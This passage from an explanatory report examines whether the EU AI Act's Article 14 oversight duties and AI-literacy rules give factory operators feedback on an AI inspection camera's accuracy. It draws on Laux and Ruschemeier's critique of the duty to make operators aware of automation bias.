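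In August 2026, EUROGIP reported that no harmonised standards on AI were available under the Machinery Regulation. Until there are some, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act to show that they comply.

### Does anyone have to give operators feedback?

Article 14 is the part of the AI Act closest to trust calibration. It requires suppliers of high-risk AI to enable the people who oversee a system to understand its capacities and limitations, monitor it for unexpected performance, interpret its output, override it and stop it (European Commission, *Article 14*). Suppliers must also enable these people to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

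The article doesn't explicitly require that operators be told whether the system was right in each case or how often it has been right overall. It isn't binding yet, because the high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027. For machinery, its content will have effect only through the requirements that the Commission adds to the Machinery Regulation.

The duty to enable monitoring arguably implies some performance feedback. If a detector gives no sign of its errors, an operator who sees only its output can't notice that it has got worse. A supplier who took the duty seriously might therefore have to provide audits or test cases. But the supplier has to enable monitoring only "as appropriate and proportionate", which could allow it to offer a manual and a status screen instead.

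The Commission's new requirements could go further than Article 14. They must also reflect the AI Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, which cover accuracy and transparency, and its rules on monitoring products after sale. This monitoring could produce the performance figures that operators lack, but operators would benefit only if someone gave them the figures.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise the duty to enable awareness of automation bias because it falls on the supplier, while the company using the system controls many of the causes, such as workload, training and the working environment. In the casting cell, the supplier could open the manual with a warning about over-reliance while the factory kept the line running at 29 seconds a casting. Laux and Ruschemeier fear that suppliers will treat the duty as mere notification. They argue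 for reading it as a duty to take measures that reduce the bias, and want future standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI.

They also expect the duty to be hard to enforce, because proving that an operator relied too much on a system usually requires knowing the right answer. The lack of ground truth prevents workers from calibrating their trust, and it would also make it hard for an inspector or a court to show that they had failed to calibrate it. A record of many decisions would be better evidence than one defective casting. Laux and Ruschemeier mention such records among the measures proposed against racial and gender bias in American courts.

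Awareness of automation bias could also have the wrong effect. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that measures against this bias may lead people to discount good output. In the casting cell, a general warning might only lead the worker to recheck more castings at random.

Companies that supply or use AI must also take measures to support the AI literacy of the staff who work with it. This duty already applies to the casting camera, even though the camera is probably not high-risk. The European Union's July amendment kept the duty but clarified that companies need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge. A factory could use the training to explain why workers can learn nothing from the camera's flags about the defects it misses. It could also meet the duty with a general AI course that doesn't tell workers how well the camera performs.

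Read literally, the amended law will exclude high-risk AI in machinery from this duty once the classification takes effect in August 2028. The casting worker's employer would then have to support AI literacy for the inspection camera but not for an ML detector that determines whether the arm stops, unless the Commission adds a similar duty to the machinery requirements.
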